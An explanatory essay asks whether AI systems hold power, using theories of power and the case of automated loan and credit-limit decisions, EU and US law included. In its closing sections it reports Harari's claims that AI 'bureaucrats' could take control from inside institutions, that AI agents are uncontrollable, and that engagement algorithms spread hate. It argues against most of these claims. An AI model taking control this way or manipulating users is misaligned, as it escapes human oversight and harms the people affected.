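# Can AI systems hold power, and why are automated decisions hard to take back?

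## What is power, and what does it take to have it?

Organisations now hand many decisions about people to software. Lenders use it to approve or refuse credit, governments to allocate visas and welfare, and employers to monitor staff. An automated decision is a decision about a person or case that software makes, or settles in practice, without a fresh human judgement. Delegation means giving another agent or system the task of deciding while keeping at least a nominal right to take it back. That right can be hard to use under lock-in, when an arrangement persists because leaving it is too difficult or expensive, even if a better one exists. Some writers think the systems given these tasks hold power, while others think the power stays with the people who deploy them.

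Suppose a woman applies for a loan, and software scores her application and refuses it within seconds, without anyone at the bank reading it. One observer concludes that the software has power over her, because it determined whether she got the money. Another thinks that only the bank has power over her, because it chose the software, set it up and can switch it off. The two may agree on every fact about how the refusal happened. The sociologist Steven Lukes (2021), in *Power*, holds that many disputes about power have this form. People with different moral and political views can accept the same facts and still disagree about where power lies, because they disagree about what should count as power.

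### Power over and power to

Discussions of power usually start from a definition that the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed in *The Concept of Power* (1957): A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. His example is a policeman at a junction where most traffic goes straight ahead. The policeman orders the cars to turn, and they do. By contrast, a man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right has no power over them, because they would have done so anyway.

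Dahl turned this into a number. Let p₁ be the probability that B does a given thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not. The amount of A's power, for that action and that means of influence, is M = p₁ − p₂. Suppose a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance if his professor threatens to fail him. The professor's power over that reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. M can also be negative, so it does not depend on A getting what A wants. Dahl's example is a father whose requests to mow the lawn reliably send his son off swimming, when the boy would otherwise have stayed at home.

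Dahl's definition fits the loan refusal awkwardly, because the refusal leaves the applicant without the money but doesn't get her to do anything in particular. The philosopher Seth Lazar also starts from Dahl's idea in *Automatic Authorities* (2024), but he lists three ways one party can have power over another: by directly affecting how well the other's life goes, by changing her options, and by influencing what she believes and wants. The refusal clearly fits the first two. Power over someone is therefore the ability to affect them substantially, or to get them to do what they would not otherwise do.

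"Power to" is the ability to bring about outcomes, whether or not anyone else is subject to it. The philosopher Peter Morriss is its best-known defender. A woman who can mend her own bicycle has the power to get to work tomorrow, even though this gives her no power over anyone. Lukes treats "power over" as one kind of "power to", the ability to change someone else's situation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg disagree and think the two are different concepts that should not be merged.

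Whoever is right about that, power to do something and power over someone don't always go together in practice, as Morriss insisted. Someone who lives where no bank operates lacks the power to borrow, but no lender has power over her. Being under someone's power isn't always bad, either. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The coach has power over the players, but it would be odd to describe them as disempowered.

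### Winning, setting the agenda, shaping wants

Dahl's work started a long debate about where to look for power. Lukes sorted the positions into three "dimensions", each of which includes something the previous one leaves out.

In the first dimension, A and B openly want different things and A prevails. For example, the applicant disputes the bank's refusal, but the bank upholds it. Researchers can study this kind of power by looking at who gets their way in recorded decisions, as Dahl and his followers did.

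The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that some conflicts never reach the point of decision. In this second dimension of power, A controls the agenda. If the bank offers no way to challenge how it scores people, their complaints about scoring won't appear in a record of disputes. Doing nothing can be enough to keep a subject out of public view. Lukes cites US Steel, whose inaction over air pollution led to public silence on the subject.

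Lukes himself added the third dimension, in which A influences what B believes and wants. B then accepts an arrangement that works against B's interests, and no grievance forms. Someone who regards her credit score as a fair judgment of her character will not complain about it, and may not even apply for credit.

This is the most contested of the three because, if B is content, it is unclear what entitles an outsider to say that B's "real" interests lie elsewhere. Critics called the idea paternalist, and some called it untestable. Lukes answers that evidence can bear on what people would otherwise have wanted, though it will never be conclusive. His example is the Indian caste system. If the lowest castes had simply accepted their rank, one would not expect them to leave when they had a way out. But at various times large numbers of Untouchables converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism,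 religions which proclaimed equality. That is decent evidence about caste, but a single claim of this type takes a lot of history to support, and comparable evidence is seldom available for a lender's customers.

### An ability, which may go unused

Lukes's 1974 account dealt only with the exercise of power. He later called this one-sided and came to see power as a capacity, which an agent can have for years without using. A judge who can impose a death sentence has more power than a judge who cannot, even in a year when neither imposes one.

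Lukes names two mistakes that follow from forgetting this. The "exercise fallacy" equates power with the events in which someone uses it, so that only winners of actual conflicts count as powerful. The "vehicle fallacy" equates power with the resources that go into it, such as money or weapons. He observes that the United States had military superiority in Vietnam and postwar Iraq but discovered that this was not the same as having power there. Resources and victories are only evidence of power.

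If the capacity to affect people were enough for power, a hurricane would have it. The standard explanation for why it doesn't, which Lukes takes from Aristotle by way of the philosopher Anthony Kenny, is that human powers are typically "two-way". A person who has everything she needs to do something may still choose not to do it, whereas fire burns dry wood whenever the two meet. Pablo Gilabert draws nearly the same line in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, where agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. Water can dissolve sugar, but it does not do so voluntarily. Nor does a person exercise power in Gilabert's sense when he falls into a pond by accident and his body displaces water.

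New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina illustrates the difference. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (Hayward and Lukes, 2012), a written debate between two theorists of power, Lukes describes the housing shortage that nearly doubled rents in the city. The storm wrecked the homes. Two years later, the federal emergency agency announced that it would close its trailer camps for victims, and the city housing authority approved demolishing 4,000 damaged public housing units to make way for projects that many former residents could not afford. Lukes looks for power among the officials rather than in the storm, because the officials could have acted differently.

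### Do only agents have power?

The political scientist Clarissa Hayward thinks Lukes draws the boundary of power in the wrong place. Her evidence is the American housing market. During the twentieth century, industry and middle-class white families left the older cities, most of them for ordinary reasons such as lower taxes or better services. Their departure drained the cities' tax base just as large numbers of Black Americans were arriving from the rural South, and it left poor and Black residents with worse homes and schools. Nobody planned this result, but unlike a storm, it came from human arrangements that people could have changed. Hayward argues that if theorists study power because they care about avoidable limits on freedom, they have no good reason to leave out limits of this kind.

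Lazar associates the wider view, that people can be subject to the power of social structures, with the philosopher Sally Haslanger. A social structure is roughly a network of roles, incentives, norms and shared assumptions that reliably produces certain outcomes for certain sorts of people. It can affect someone in a way that would count as an exercise of power if a person did it. The French philosopher Michel Foucault often gets credit for a more radical view, that power runs through all of social life and helps to make people who they are. But his texts can be read either way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites his remark that talk of structures of power presupposes that certain persons exercise power over others.

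Lukes agrees with Hayward that the housing pattern is bad and that structures explain much of it, but he wants to keep the word "power" for the part that somebody could have changed. In his view, a zoning official who could have opened a suburb to cheaper housing had power. Hayward points out that voters and competition with neighbouring towns constrained that official. Lukes replies that this shows the limits of the official's power. He also worries about making it too easy for people in authority to blame the system, as they like to do.

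Keith Dowding, a political scientist, is stricter still. He thinks it is a mistake to infer that structures have power from the fact that power has a structure. He calls a group "systematically lucky" when the way society is arranged gets it what it wants without its having to act, and his main example is capitalists in a capitalist democracy. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund (2005) accept that power belongs to agents but think Dowding holds too few of them responsible. They argue that business owners constrain politicians just by running their businesses, since elections depend on the state of the economy. They also point out that the Scandinavian countries are capitalist but distribute income quite differently, so the owners' advantage depends partly on political choices, which the word "luck" obscures.

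This is partly a dispute over a word, and Lazar concedes that ordinary English allows both uses. But the choice matters for the refused loan. If structures have power, the first observer is right simply because the scoring software is part of a structure that shapes people's lives, whether or not it is an agent. The bank's filing system would then have power in the same sense, so this usage doesn't address what the two observers disagree about, which is whether the software is more than equipment. The agent-based usage keeps that question open, but it requires an account of what an agent is.

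### How little an agent can be

Lukes counts states, companies, associations and clubs among the agents that have power. A company feels nothing, so a holder of power need not itself be conscious. But the comparison between companies and AI systems is limited, because on Lukes's view a company could have acted differently when its members could have organised themselves to act differently, and those members are conscious people.

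Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, describes a thinner, functional kind of agency: the ability of a computing system to perceive changes in its environment and act on them. Taken alone this is too thin, because a thermostat has it. Adding the two-way condition gives a workable minimum. An agent, for the purpose of having power, is something that takes in information about its situation, acts on it, and could have acted differently. Lazar is explicit that this is a lower bar than moral agency, and that clearing it would not show a system to be sentient or conscious. (His test for whether a computing system itself has power adds that no one else effectively controls it.)

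Lukes would disagree with part of this, because he thinks the point of locating power is to assign responsibility. A drug company that markets a dangerous drug has power of life and death over its customers even if its managers did not know of the danger, because they could have found out. But cigarette companies did not exercise that power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. On this view, software is a poor candidate for having power, because it seems that nobody could sensibly hold it to account.

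Morriss saw a looser connection between power and responsibility, and he seems to be right. Showing that you lacked the power to prevent something can clear you of responsibility for it, so responsibility requires power. But someone can have power without being responsible for it. A two-year-old can determine whether the whole household sleeps at night. Her parents would readily admit that she has some power over them, but they don't hold her morally responsible for it.

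The harder condition is the ability to act differently. Kenny's two-way powers are those an agent exercises at will, and Gilabert writes about determining outcomes voluntarily. Neither phrase has an agreed meaning for a program. A simple program that applies fixed rules will always return the same answer to the same application.

### How much power

Having some power over someone is cheap. Lazar proposes three measures of how much it amounts to.

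- Degree is how substantial and robust A's effects on B can be. Power over whether someone lives ranks far above power over which advertisements she sees.
- Scope is how much of B's life, and how many of B's choices, A can affect. A lender that can refuse a mortgage may have a large effect on one part of an applicant's life and none on the rest.
- Concentration is how many people A has power over, taking degree and scope into account for each of them.

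A small degree of power over each person can add up. Lazar gives the example of someone who can shift each voter in an evenly divided electorate by a fraction of a per cent. No single voter has much to fear from that influence, but it could decide the election. Similarly, a credit-scoring model with the same prejudice as a loan officer affects everyone its users score, not just the people who come to her desk.

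No formula combines the measures. Dahl tried to find one for his own list, which was close to Lazar's, and gave up. He could almost certainly get ten students to turn up for an examination on a Friday afternoon. The New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. Dahl thought that any answer about who had more power would be arbitrary unless one was prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable. Lukes further concludes that overall comparisons always involve a value judgement about which outcomes matter more. A credit model may well have more power than the loan officer it replaced, but that depends on how one weighs the number of people affected against what happens to each of them.

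## When software decides on a loan, who has decided?

The lender usually decides, with help from other organisations that supply records, scores and models. People at the lender and these other organisations make most of the choices that determine the outcome before the applicant fills in a form, and the software applies those choices in seconds.

### From credit file to refusal letter

The process starts with a credit bureau, a company that collects lenders' records of how much each customer owes and whether she pays on time. When the applicant asks for a loan, the new lender buys her file. Several parties could already have changed the outcome. An earlier lender may have reported a missed payment that never happened, and the bureau may have failed to correct it. The applicant could also have paid a bill on time or disputed a false entry.

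The next step is the score, a number that summarises the file. The bureau may calculate it, or a separate vendor may supply the formula. The German bureau SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as its members did, as the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Whoever designs the score chooses which characteristics make two people comparable and how much each one counts. A lender that dislikes a score can often use another, but the government-backed companies that buy US mortgages long required scores from a single firm, FICO.

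Many lenders then run a model of their own. Bord, Kovacs and Moran explain in *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (2025) that a US card issuer has three main sources of information about a new customer: her credit score, her credit report and the income she states. The model uses information like this to estimate the probability that she will default, meaning fail to repay. Its builders choose which past loans it learns from and how late a payment must be to count as a default. They may work for the lender or for a supplier. More than 100 banks and credit unions use models from one American company, Upstart (2026), so a change by its engineers could alter decisions at many lenders at once.

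The lender turns the estimate into a decision by setting a cutoff, the highest probability of default it will accept. Regulators limit this choice. For example, US card issuers may lend only what a customer can reasonably repay given her income and other debts, although Bord and colleagues cite research which found that this rule seldom constrains them.

Loan buyers also influence the cutoff. Many lenders sell their loans to investors, often through securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling claims on the repayments. In April 2026 the rating agency KBRA (2026) gave preliminary ratings to a $320 million bundle of loans made through Upstart, the 50th such bundle. Upstart (2025) told its shareholders that an earlier one had 30 investors. These investors don't pick applicants, but they decide what to pay for the loans, and the less they pay, the less a lender can earn from a risky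 borrower. They have good reason to watch the models, since whoever holds a loan bears the loss if the forecast was too optimistic. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), Upstart disclosed that it expected most personal loans from five quarters of 2023 and 2024 to fall short of their target returns.

Finally, the software approves the applicant if her estimated probability of default is below the cutoff and refuses her if it is above. This is the only step at which nobody has a choice left to make, even though it looks like the decision.

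Some lenders pass borderline or incomplete applications to an employee, who can overturn the software's result. But experiments suggest that reviewers who are free to disagree with software don't always judge independently. If the refusal stands, the lender writes to the applicant with its reasons. The letter comes too late to affect this decision, but it may help the applicant correct an error or succeed next time.

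### Moving the cutoff, then replacing the model

A small calculation helps to separate the lender's influence from the model builder's. Suppose that a loan earns the lender 300 if the borrower repays and loses it 2,700 if she defaults. If p is the probability of default, the expected profit is

300(1 − p) − 2,700p = 300 − 3,000p.

This is positive as long as p is below 300/3,000, so the lender sets its cutoff at 10%. The model rates an applicant at 8%. The expected profit from lending to her is 60, so the lender approves her.

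If the gain on a good loan falls to 200, perhaps because investors have started paying less for the lender's loans, the expected profit becomes 200 − 2,900p and the cutoff drops to 200/2,900, or 6.9%. Lending to the same applicant now has an expected loss of 32, so the lender refuses her. Neither her finances nor the model has changed, and the model's estimate for her is still 8%.

The model's rating therefore didn't determine whether she got the money. The lender could have reversed the outcome by accepting a loss on borrowers like her, and the investors could have prevented it by paying the old price. A lender under pressure from competitors may not be able to afford such losses for long. But Lukes's reply to Hayward about the zoning official applies here too. Such pressure limits the lender's power but doesn't show that the lender has none.

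If the gain returns to 300 and the cutoff to 10%, but a new model rates the applicant at 12%, the expected loss is 60 and the lender refuses her again. This time the lender's attitude to risk is the same, and the refusal comes from the difference between the two models. Whoever built the new model and whoever decided to install it both had some power over the result. In a bank that builds its own models, both belong to one organisation. A vendor that updates a model rented by many lenders can change what happens to an applicant it has never heard of, and the lender may not notice.

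Both models may be right about her, because an estimated probability describes a group. Suppose that 80 out of 1,000 past borrowers with a payment record like hers defaulted, and that 120 out of 1,000 with a job history like hers did. A model that relies on payment records will rate her at 8%, and one that relies on job histories will rate her at 12%. Both percentages are accurate for their groups. She will either repay or default, and one result can't show which percentage was correct for her. The lender can test the models on thousands of loans and may find that the second predicts better overall. That is a good reason to use it, but it doesn't show that 12% was the right figure for her. A model builder can therefore change the outcome of her application, without making any mistake, by choosing which past borrowers to compare her with.

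The two changes also affect other applicants differently. Lowering the cutoff from 10% to 6.9% reduces the number of people who get credit, because it shuts out everyone the model rates between those figures and helps nobody. Replacing the model mainly changes which people get credit. Some applicants whom the old model would have turned away now get loans, others lose them, and the total number of loans may stay the same. A regulator that watched only the approval rate would notice the lower cutoff but could easily miss the new model.

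Neither change gives much support to the idea that the model itself has power over the applicant. The model affects her, but having power also requires being able to act differently, and only the organisations around the model clearly meet this condition.

The philosopher Jonne Maas (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about a loan algorithm in *Machine learning and power relations*. Maas argues that an applicant depends on the bank to approve her loan, and that this dependence gives the bank power over her. The applicant also depends on the system's developers, because the bank acts through the system they shaped. Maas's definition of developers includes the managers who decide what error rate is acceptable as well as the programmers who write the code.

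Maas considers the objection that so many people contribute to such a system that each has negligible influence. She replies that one should look at them together. This works well for the bank, whose managers can get its staff to change course. It works less well for the bureau, the vendor, the bank and the investors as a group, because they have no shared way of making decisions. Each has some power over the applicant, but treating them as one powerful agent would be misleading.

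### How much lending runs without a person?

Upstart arranged 574,089 loans, worth $4.1 billion, in the third quarter of 2026, and it describes more than 90% of its loans as fully automated. PYMNTS reported in *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves* that the share was 91% a year earlier. The share therefore remained above 90% as the number of loans grew by 34%.

The figure covers only loans that borrowers received, so it doesn't show how often a person looked at a refusal. The company says only that there was no human intervention "by Upstart", so the banks that use its models may have intervened in some cases. And because Upstart's business is selling automated lending, its share of automated loans is probably well above that of an ordinary bank. Still, the figure shows that a lender can make hundreds of thousands of loans in three months with staff stepping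 in on fewer than one in ten.

Credit cards offer broader evidence, though only about existing customers. Bord, Kovacs and Moran, economists at the Federal Reserve and King's Business School in London, used monthly records that 26 large US banks filed with the Federal Reserve between 2014 and 2024. These banks hold more than 70% of US card balances. Unlike ordinary credit bureau files, the records show whether the bank or the customer started each change in a credit limit. The economists found that banks started 75–80% of limit increases in recent years.

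Each year about 12% of cards get a higher limit, which adds about $160 billion of available credit, according to a later summary by Bord, Kovacs and Moran (2026), *More Credit, More Debt*. For customers with poor credit scores, later decisions to raise the limit can matter more than the original approval. Their cards start with an average limit of $700 and reach $2,700 after five years. Part of that rise occurs because weaker accounts close and drop out of the average, but among cards that stayed open through 2024, the average still rose from $1,300 to $2,300.

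The "four in five" figure shows who initiated the limit increases, not how many of them software decided. An employee could have approved some of the increases that banks initiated, and software may well have decided many of those that customers requested. The researchers could not see the banks' algorithms, but they found that banks that mention artificial intelligence or machine learning more often in their annual reports have more customer debt that depends on limit increases. That fits their account, but counting words in annual reports is a crude way to measure what a bank's software does.

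Who gets an increase is more relevant to power. Most of the profit in the card business comes from interest paid by cardholders who carry debt from month to month. Almost 4% of these cardholders get a bank-initiated increase each quarter, compared with 2% of customers who always pay in full. When customers ask for an increase, the two groups get one at the same rate. Cardholders carrying debt worth 30–70% of their limit are the most likely to get an unrequested increase. Being in that range raises the chance about as much as having a credit score 60 points higher.

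Perhaps no bank employee ever decided to favour people with half-used limits. Many card companies run large experiments in which they vary the limits, observe which changes are profitable and adjust their rules. Staff choose the goal, and the software finds the customers who serve it. The bank may not have predicted who those customers would be, but the outcome still follows its interests closely. This supports the view that the bank has the power much more than the view that the software has taken it.

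In the second quarter of 2020, as the pandemic spread, limit increases plummeted because of concern about customers' finances. It was the only period in the data when cuts outnumbered increases. The study doesn't describe how the banks did this, and some of their models may have reacted to new data by themselves. Still, such a sharp change within one quarter suggests that people at the banks could tighten the rules quickly when they wanted to, in effect moving the cutoff on a large scale.

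These decisions also affect how much customers borrow. In the months after an increase, the average customer's interest-bearing debt grows by about 30% of the extra credit. This happens even among people who were far below their old limit. A bank that raises someone's limit unasked changes her options, and it can expect many people in her position to borrow more.

### Is the score already a decision?

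Under European law, an applicant's rights can depend on which of these steps counts as the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

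The SCHUFA case was about who owes the applicant these things. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

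The CJEU held in December 2023 that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision. It read "decision" broadly, to include anything that significantly affects a person. The effect was significant here because, as the German court that referred the case had found, banks refuse consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. If lenders draw so strongly on the score that it plays a determining role, the bureau has made a decision within the meaning of Article 22.

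The Court also gave a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau would not have to explain its scoring. The bank would generally be unable to explain the score either, because it doesn't know how the bureau calculated it, so an applicant could ask both and still get no explanation.

This is a sensible reason for giving the bureau legal duties, but it is weak evidence about who had more power over OQ. The Court would have had the same worry about a gap in protection even if banks could easily have ignored the score. The finding that banks almost never ignored it is more relevant. In the worked example, the bureau supplies the 12% and the bank chooses the 10%. If banks hardly ever lend to someone with a bad score, the bureau's number determines the outcome in practice. But banks choose to follow it, and a bank could start giving it less weight at any time.

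The same score may count as an automated decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score, but only as information at a bank that treats it as one factor among many. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends partly on how its clients use its scores. After the ruling, the German court still had to determine whether German law contained a valid exception that allowed the scoring, according to the Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

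### What an explanation has to contain

In a second case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Yet the score that the bureau disclosed to her was good, according to the commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court found that the bureau had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling then asked the CJEU what the bureau had to do.

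According to the CJEU's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. One suitable method may be to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because hardly anyone could learn from it why she was refused. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against hers. National law may not protect trade secrets automatically. According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the duty also covers the mismatch that puzzled CK, so the bureau must explain how it reached its real assessment if that differed from the one it showed her.

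Working out which factor caused a refusal can be hard even when the rule is simple. The computer scientist Anupam Datta gives an example in Fortune's *Did Artificial Intelligence Deny You Credit?* (2017). A lender approves anyone who meets two of three conditions: a credit score above 600, owning a car and having repaid a home loan. Alice has a score of 730 but has no car and has never had a home loan, so the lender refuses her. Either a car or a repaid home loan would have changed the result, so it isn't obvious which missing condition caused the refusal.

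Datta and his colleagues measure a factor's influence by changing it at random while holding the others fixed, then counting how often the outcome changes. For factors that work together, they use the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a joint result among its contributors. Datta compares the three conditions to judges on a panel. Most applicants satisfy the first judge, but very few satisfy the third, the car, so it is usually the swing vote. He therefore names the car as the main reason for Alice's refusal.

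Explanations of this type vary the applicant's data and hold the lender's rule fixed, so they can show applicants what to improve but not how a change in the rule affected them. For the applicant whom the lender refused when its gain fell from 300 to 200, an analysis of her data might correctly show that lower debts would have got her the loan. It would not show that the lender had turned her approval into a refusal by becoming stricter. The CJEU's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result has the same limitation.

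### The rules in late 2026

The main US rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, applies whether or not a score counts as a decision. A lender must give a reason when it rejects an application for a new card, refuses a customer's request for a higher limit or cuts an existing limit. The lender has this duty whether a loan officer or a model judged the application. Datta notes that giving a reason was easy enough when people made the decisions, since a loan officer could say that the applicant's income was too low. When a lender uses a complex model, the reason is much harder to work out.

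Bord and colleagues point out that the Act's duty to give reasons doesn't cover increases that banks initiate. Customers who get an increase are unlikely to complain about the lack of a letter. But a customer whom the software passes over hasn't asked for anything the bank could reject, so she gets no explanation and probably never learns that the bank considered her.

Other countries regulate these increases more strictly. Australia has banned bank-initiated increases since 2018, and Canada requires the customer's consent each time. The UK prohibits increases for people who have paid more in interest and fees than toward the debt itself for at least a year. EU member states have until 20 November 2026 to stop lenders from raising limits without the customer's request or approval. Regulators therefore have considerable power over this step. The same model can raise a customer's limit without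 her consent in the United States, but only with her consent in Canada and only at her request in Australia.

It is less certain whether such restrictions help customers. Bord and colleagues built a model of household borrowing in which some people struggle with self-control. In the model, banning increases for those who carry debt improved average welfare by the equivalent of a 1.1% rise in consumption, though households without self-control problems lost slightly. Requiring consent gave similar results if people understood their own weakness, but worked less well if they didn't, presumably because they would agree to the increases. These results depend on how common self-control problems are, which the bank records can't show directly.

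The EU has postponed its most detailed requirements for credit models. Its AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation, risk management and human oversight. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of these duties for credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, an applicant in the EU who wants to challenge an automated refusal has to rely mainly on the GDPR and the two CJEU judgments.

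## Is the power the machine's own, or does it only appear to be?

The GDPR and the two CJEU judgments place duties on credit bureaus and lenders, not on their software. This is consistent with the instrument view, on which AI systems are tools and the power belongs to those who design or deploy them. On the rival actor view, some AI systems hold power themselves. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar explains why the actor view is tempting. If a loan officer had refused the applicant, most people would say that the officer had power over her. Software can now have the same effect on her, so it seems to have the same power.

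### The case for calling it a tool

The instrument view rests on a few facts about loan software. The software gains nothing by refusing an applicant and loses nothing if she defaults. People set its goal and cutoff, and they can switch it off.

Of these facts, the lack of a stake is the weakest evidence that software has no power. A judge should have no stake in the cases she hears, but she still has power. She does have a reputation and a conscience, which software lacks. *Taming AI* (Jones, 2026) treats this as an important difference between people and AI, because consequences and responsibility are part of human intelligence. The difference is a good reason not to hold the software responsible for a refusal, but as Morriss's two-year-old shows, someone can have power without being responsible for it.

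It matters more that other people set the goal. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar discusses the systems through which people now deal with one another, such as search engines, social networks and chatbots. He notes that self-interested people build and run these systems to pursue their own goals. When he says that such a system exercises power over its users, he generally means only that it enables the people behind it to do so. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued more bluntly in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people own robots and determine what robots do, either directly or by deciding how robots acquire their intelligence. Her point also applies to modern models that learn their rules from data, because someone still chose the data and what the model should learn to predict.

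Replacing people with software can even strengthen the owner's control. A chief executive who wants a thousand loan officers to become stricter has to persuade them, and some will quietly carry on as before. If software makes the decisions, she only has to change one number. Lazar notes that the leaders of technology companies can change how their systems treat billions of people without needing anyone else to comply willingly.

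In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) gives the example of American courts, some of which use a program called COMPAS to help decide whether to detain defendants before trial. In the past, no individual could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions at once except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Any power that judges lost by using COMPAS therefore went at least partly to the company that makes it.

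The off switch lets a lender control whether the software decides, but not what it decides. A lender that could only switch the software off would have about as much control as a train passenger with access to the emergency brake. Most lenders can also adjust the software, and this is better evidence of their power than the switch.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to treating AI as if it were a separate species. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they split the vague idea of intelligence into capability and power. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, explains that they don't take for granted that a more capable system will also be more powerful. People who fear superintelligence tend to make that assumption. Kapoor made the same point in a podcast episode summarised by the Carnegie Endowment,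 saying that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they can wield power in the real world.

This is clearly right about loans. A model on a researcher's laptop could predict every default in the country without refusing anybody. It starts to affect applicants when a lender uses it to decide who gets a loan. But this explains how a system could come to have power, not who has it afterwards. A government minister also has power only because other people appointed her and carry out her instructions, and the power is still hers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI. They may be right, but they say that "AI is normal technology" is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation about how to treat AI, so citing it as a finding that AI systems hold no power would be a mistake.

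### The case for calling it an actor

The historian Yuval Noah Harari agrees that capability needs an institution around it, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Beware the AI bureaucrats* (2024), he imagines dropping a corporate lawyer into the savannah, where her skills are worthless against a lion. Once people impose a bureaucracy on the savannah, the lions' survival depends on documents that lawyers write. An AI system would be equally helpless in the wild, but inside a bureaucracy it can have enormous effects even if it is good at only one narrow task.

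Harari's historical example is land ownership. Before writing, a field was yours if your neighbours agreed it was. Once officials in Mesopotamia recorded ownership on clay tablets, a person with the right tablet could claim a field that the neighbours thought was theirs. This gave the people who kept the records great influence, which Harari thinks AI is about to take over. He predicts that millions of "AI bureaucrats" will decide who gets a loan, a university place or a prison sentence. They may decide more fairly than people do. In his view, AI doesn't need to rebel against the system if it can take control from inside.

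Harari has since put more weight on the difference between tools and agents. In *The next 50 years* (2026), he says that Gutenberg decided to print the Bible, and that his press could not have decided to print the Quran instead. He argues that AI can make decisions and invent things, which a tool can't do. His 2026 Tanner Lecture at Oxford, summarised in Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*, gave the example of a coffee machine, which is a tool if it follows a fixed procedure but an agent if it learns its user's preferences and acts on them.

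The word "decide" is too broad to settle whether a machine holds power. In the IMF's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage* (2024), Harari called AI the first technology in history that can make decisions by itself, including financial ones. But lenders were already rejecting applicants with simple computer scoring decades earlier. If an automated refusal is enough for power to pass to a machine, it passed to those programs long ago, and AI has little to do with it. If learning makes the difference, as the coffee machine example suggests, Harari still has to explain why learning would take power away from the people who chose what the machine should learn.

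Harari's best evidence comes from social media. Companies set their algorithms to increase engagement, roughly the time and attention users give a platform. The algorithms ran experiments on millions of people in which greed, hate and fear proved effective at raising engagement, and then spread more of all three. Harari observes that newspaper editors, including Lenin and Mussolini, used to choose what the public read, and that the most influential editors today are nameless algorithms.

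A defender of the instrument view will answer that the companies chose the goal and made money from it. Lazar adds that most manipulative content still comes from people, who use the platforms to reach their victims. He also notes that Mark Zuckerberg decided to change Facebook's News Feed to spread less politically polarising material. Zuckerberg could hardly have done this if the algorithm had taken the power from him. Still, Harari has a point about the period before anyone at the companies understood what was happening, since in his account nobody there asked for hatred when they set engagement as the goal.

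Talking to the journalist Ezra Klein in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), Harari also claims that people who no longer trust governments, newspapers or scientists do trust the algorithms that show them stories about all three, and that AI agents are unpredictable and uncontrollable. If he is right about control, the instrument view loses its main support, but he offers little argument for this claim.

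The philosopher John Danaher raised a different worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). "Algocracy" is his word for a system of governance that computer algorithms organise. He argues that public decisions are legitimate partly because people can understand them and take part in making them, and that algorithms may prevent this even if they produce good results. A borrower who can't find out why a lender refused her has a similar complaint. But an algocracy doesn't require any algorithm to hold power. If officials understand their welfare software perfectly but keep its workings secret, claimants live under an algocracy in which the officials hold the power.

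Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and propose that some AI systems should count as a fourth kind of actor in society, next to people, the state and enterprises. Their examples include systems that screen job applicants and determine loan approvals. They call the claim "functional, not ontological", meaning that it concerns the role these systems play and doesn't imply that they are persons or conscious. In their view, courts and officials started treating companies as actors because it was practical, and didn't have to believe that a company had a soul to do so.

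They propose that something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions or actions that require a response, and can't easily bypass or override it. Their example is a bank that freezes an account after its fraud-detection system raises an alert. But a smoke alarm in an office tower seems to meet the criterion too, since everyone leaves when it goes off and the people working there can't overrule it. The bank chose its fraud system, just as the landlord chose the alarm, so it is odd to describe the bank as responding to another actor.

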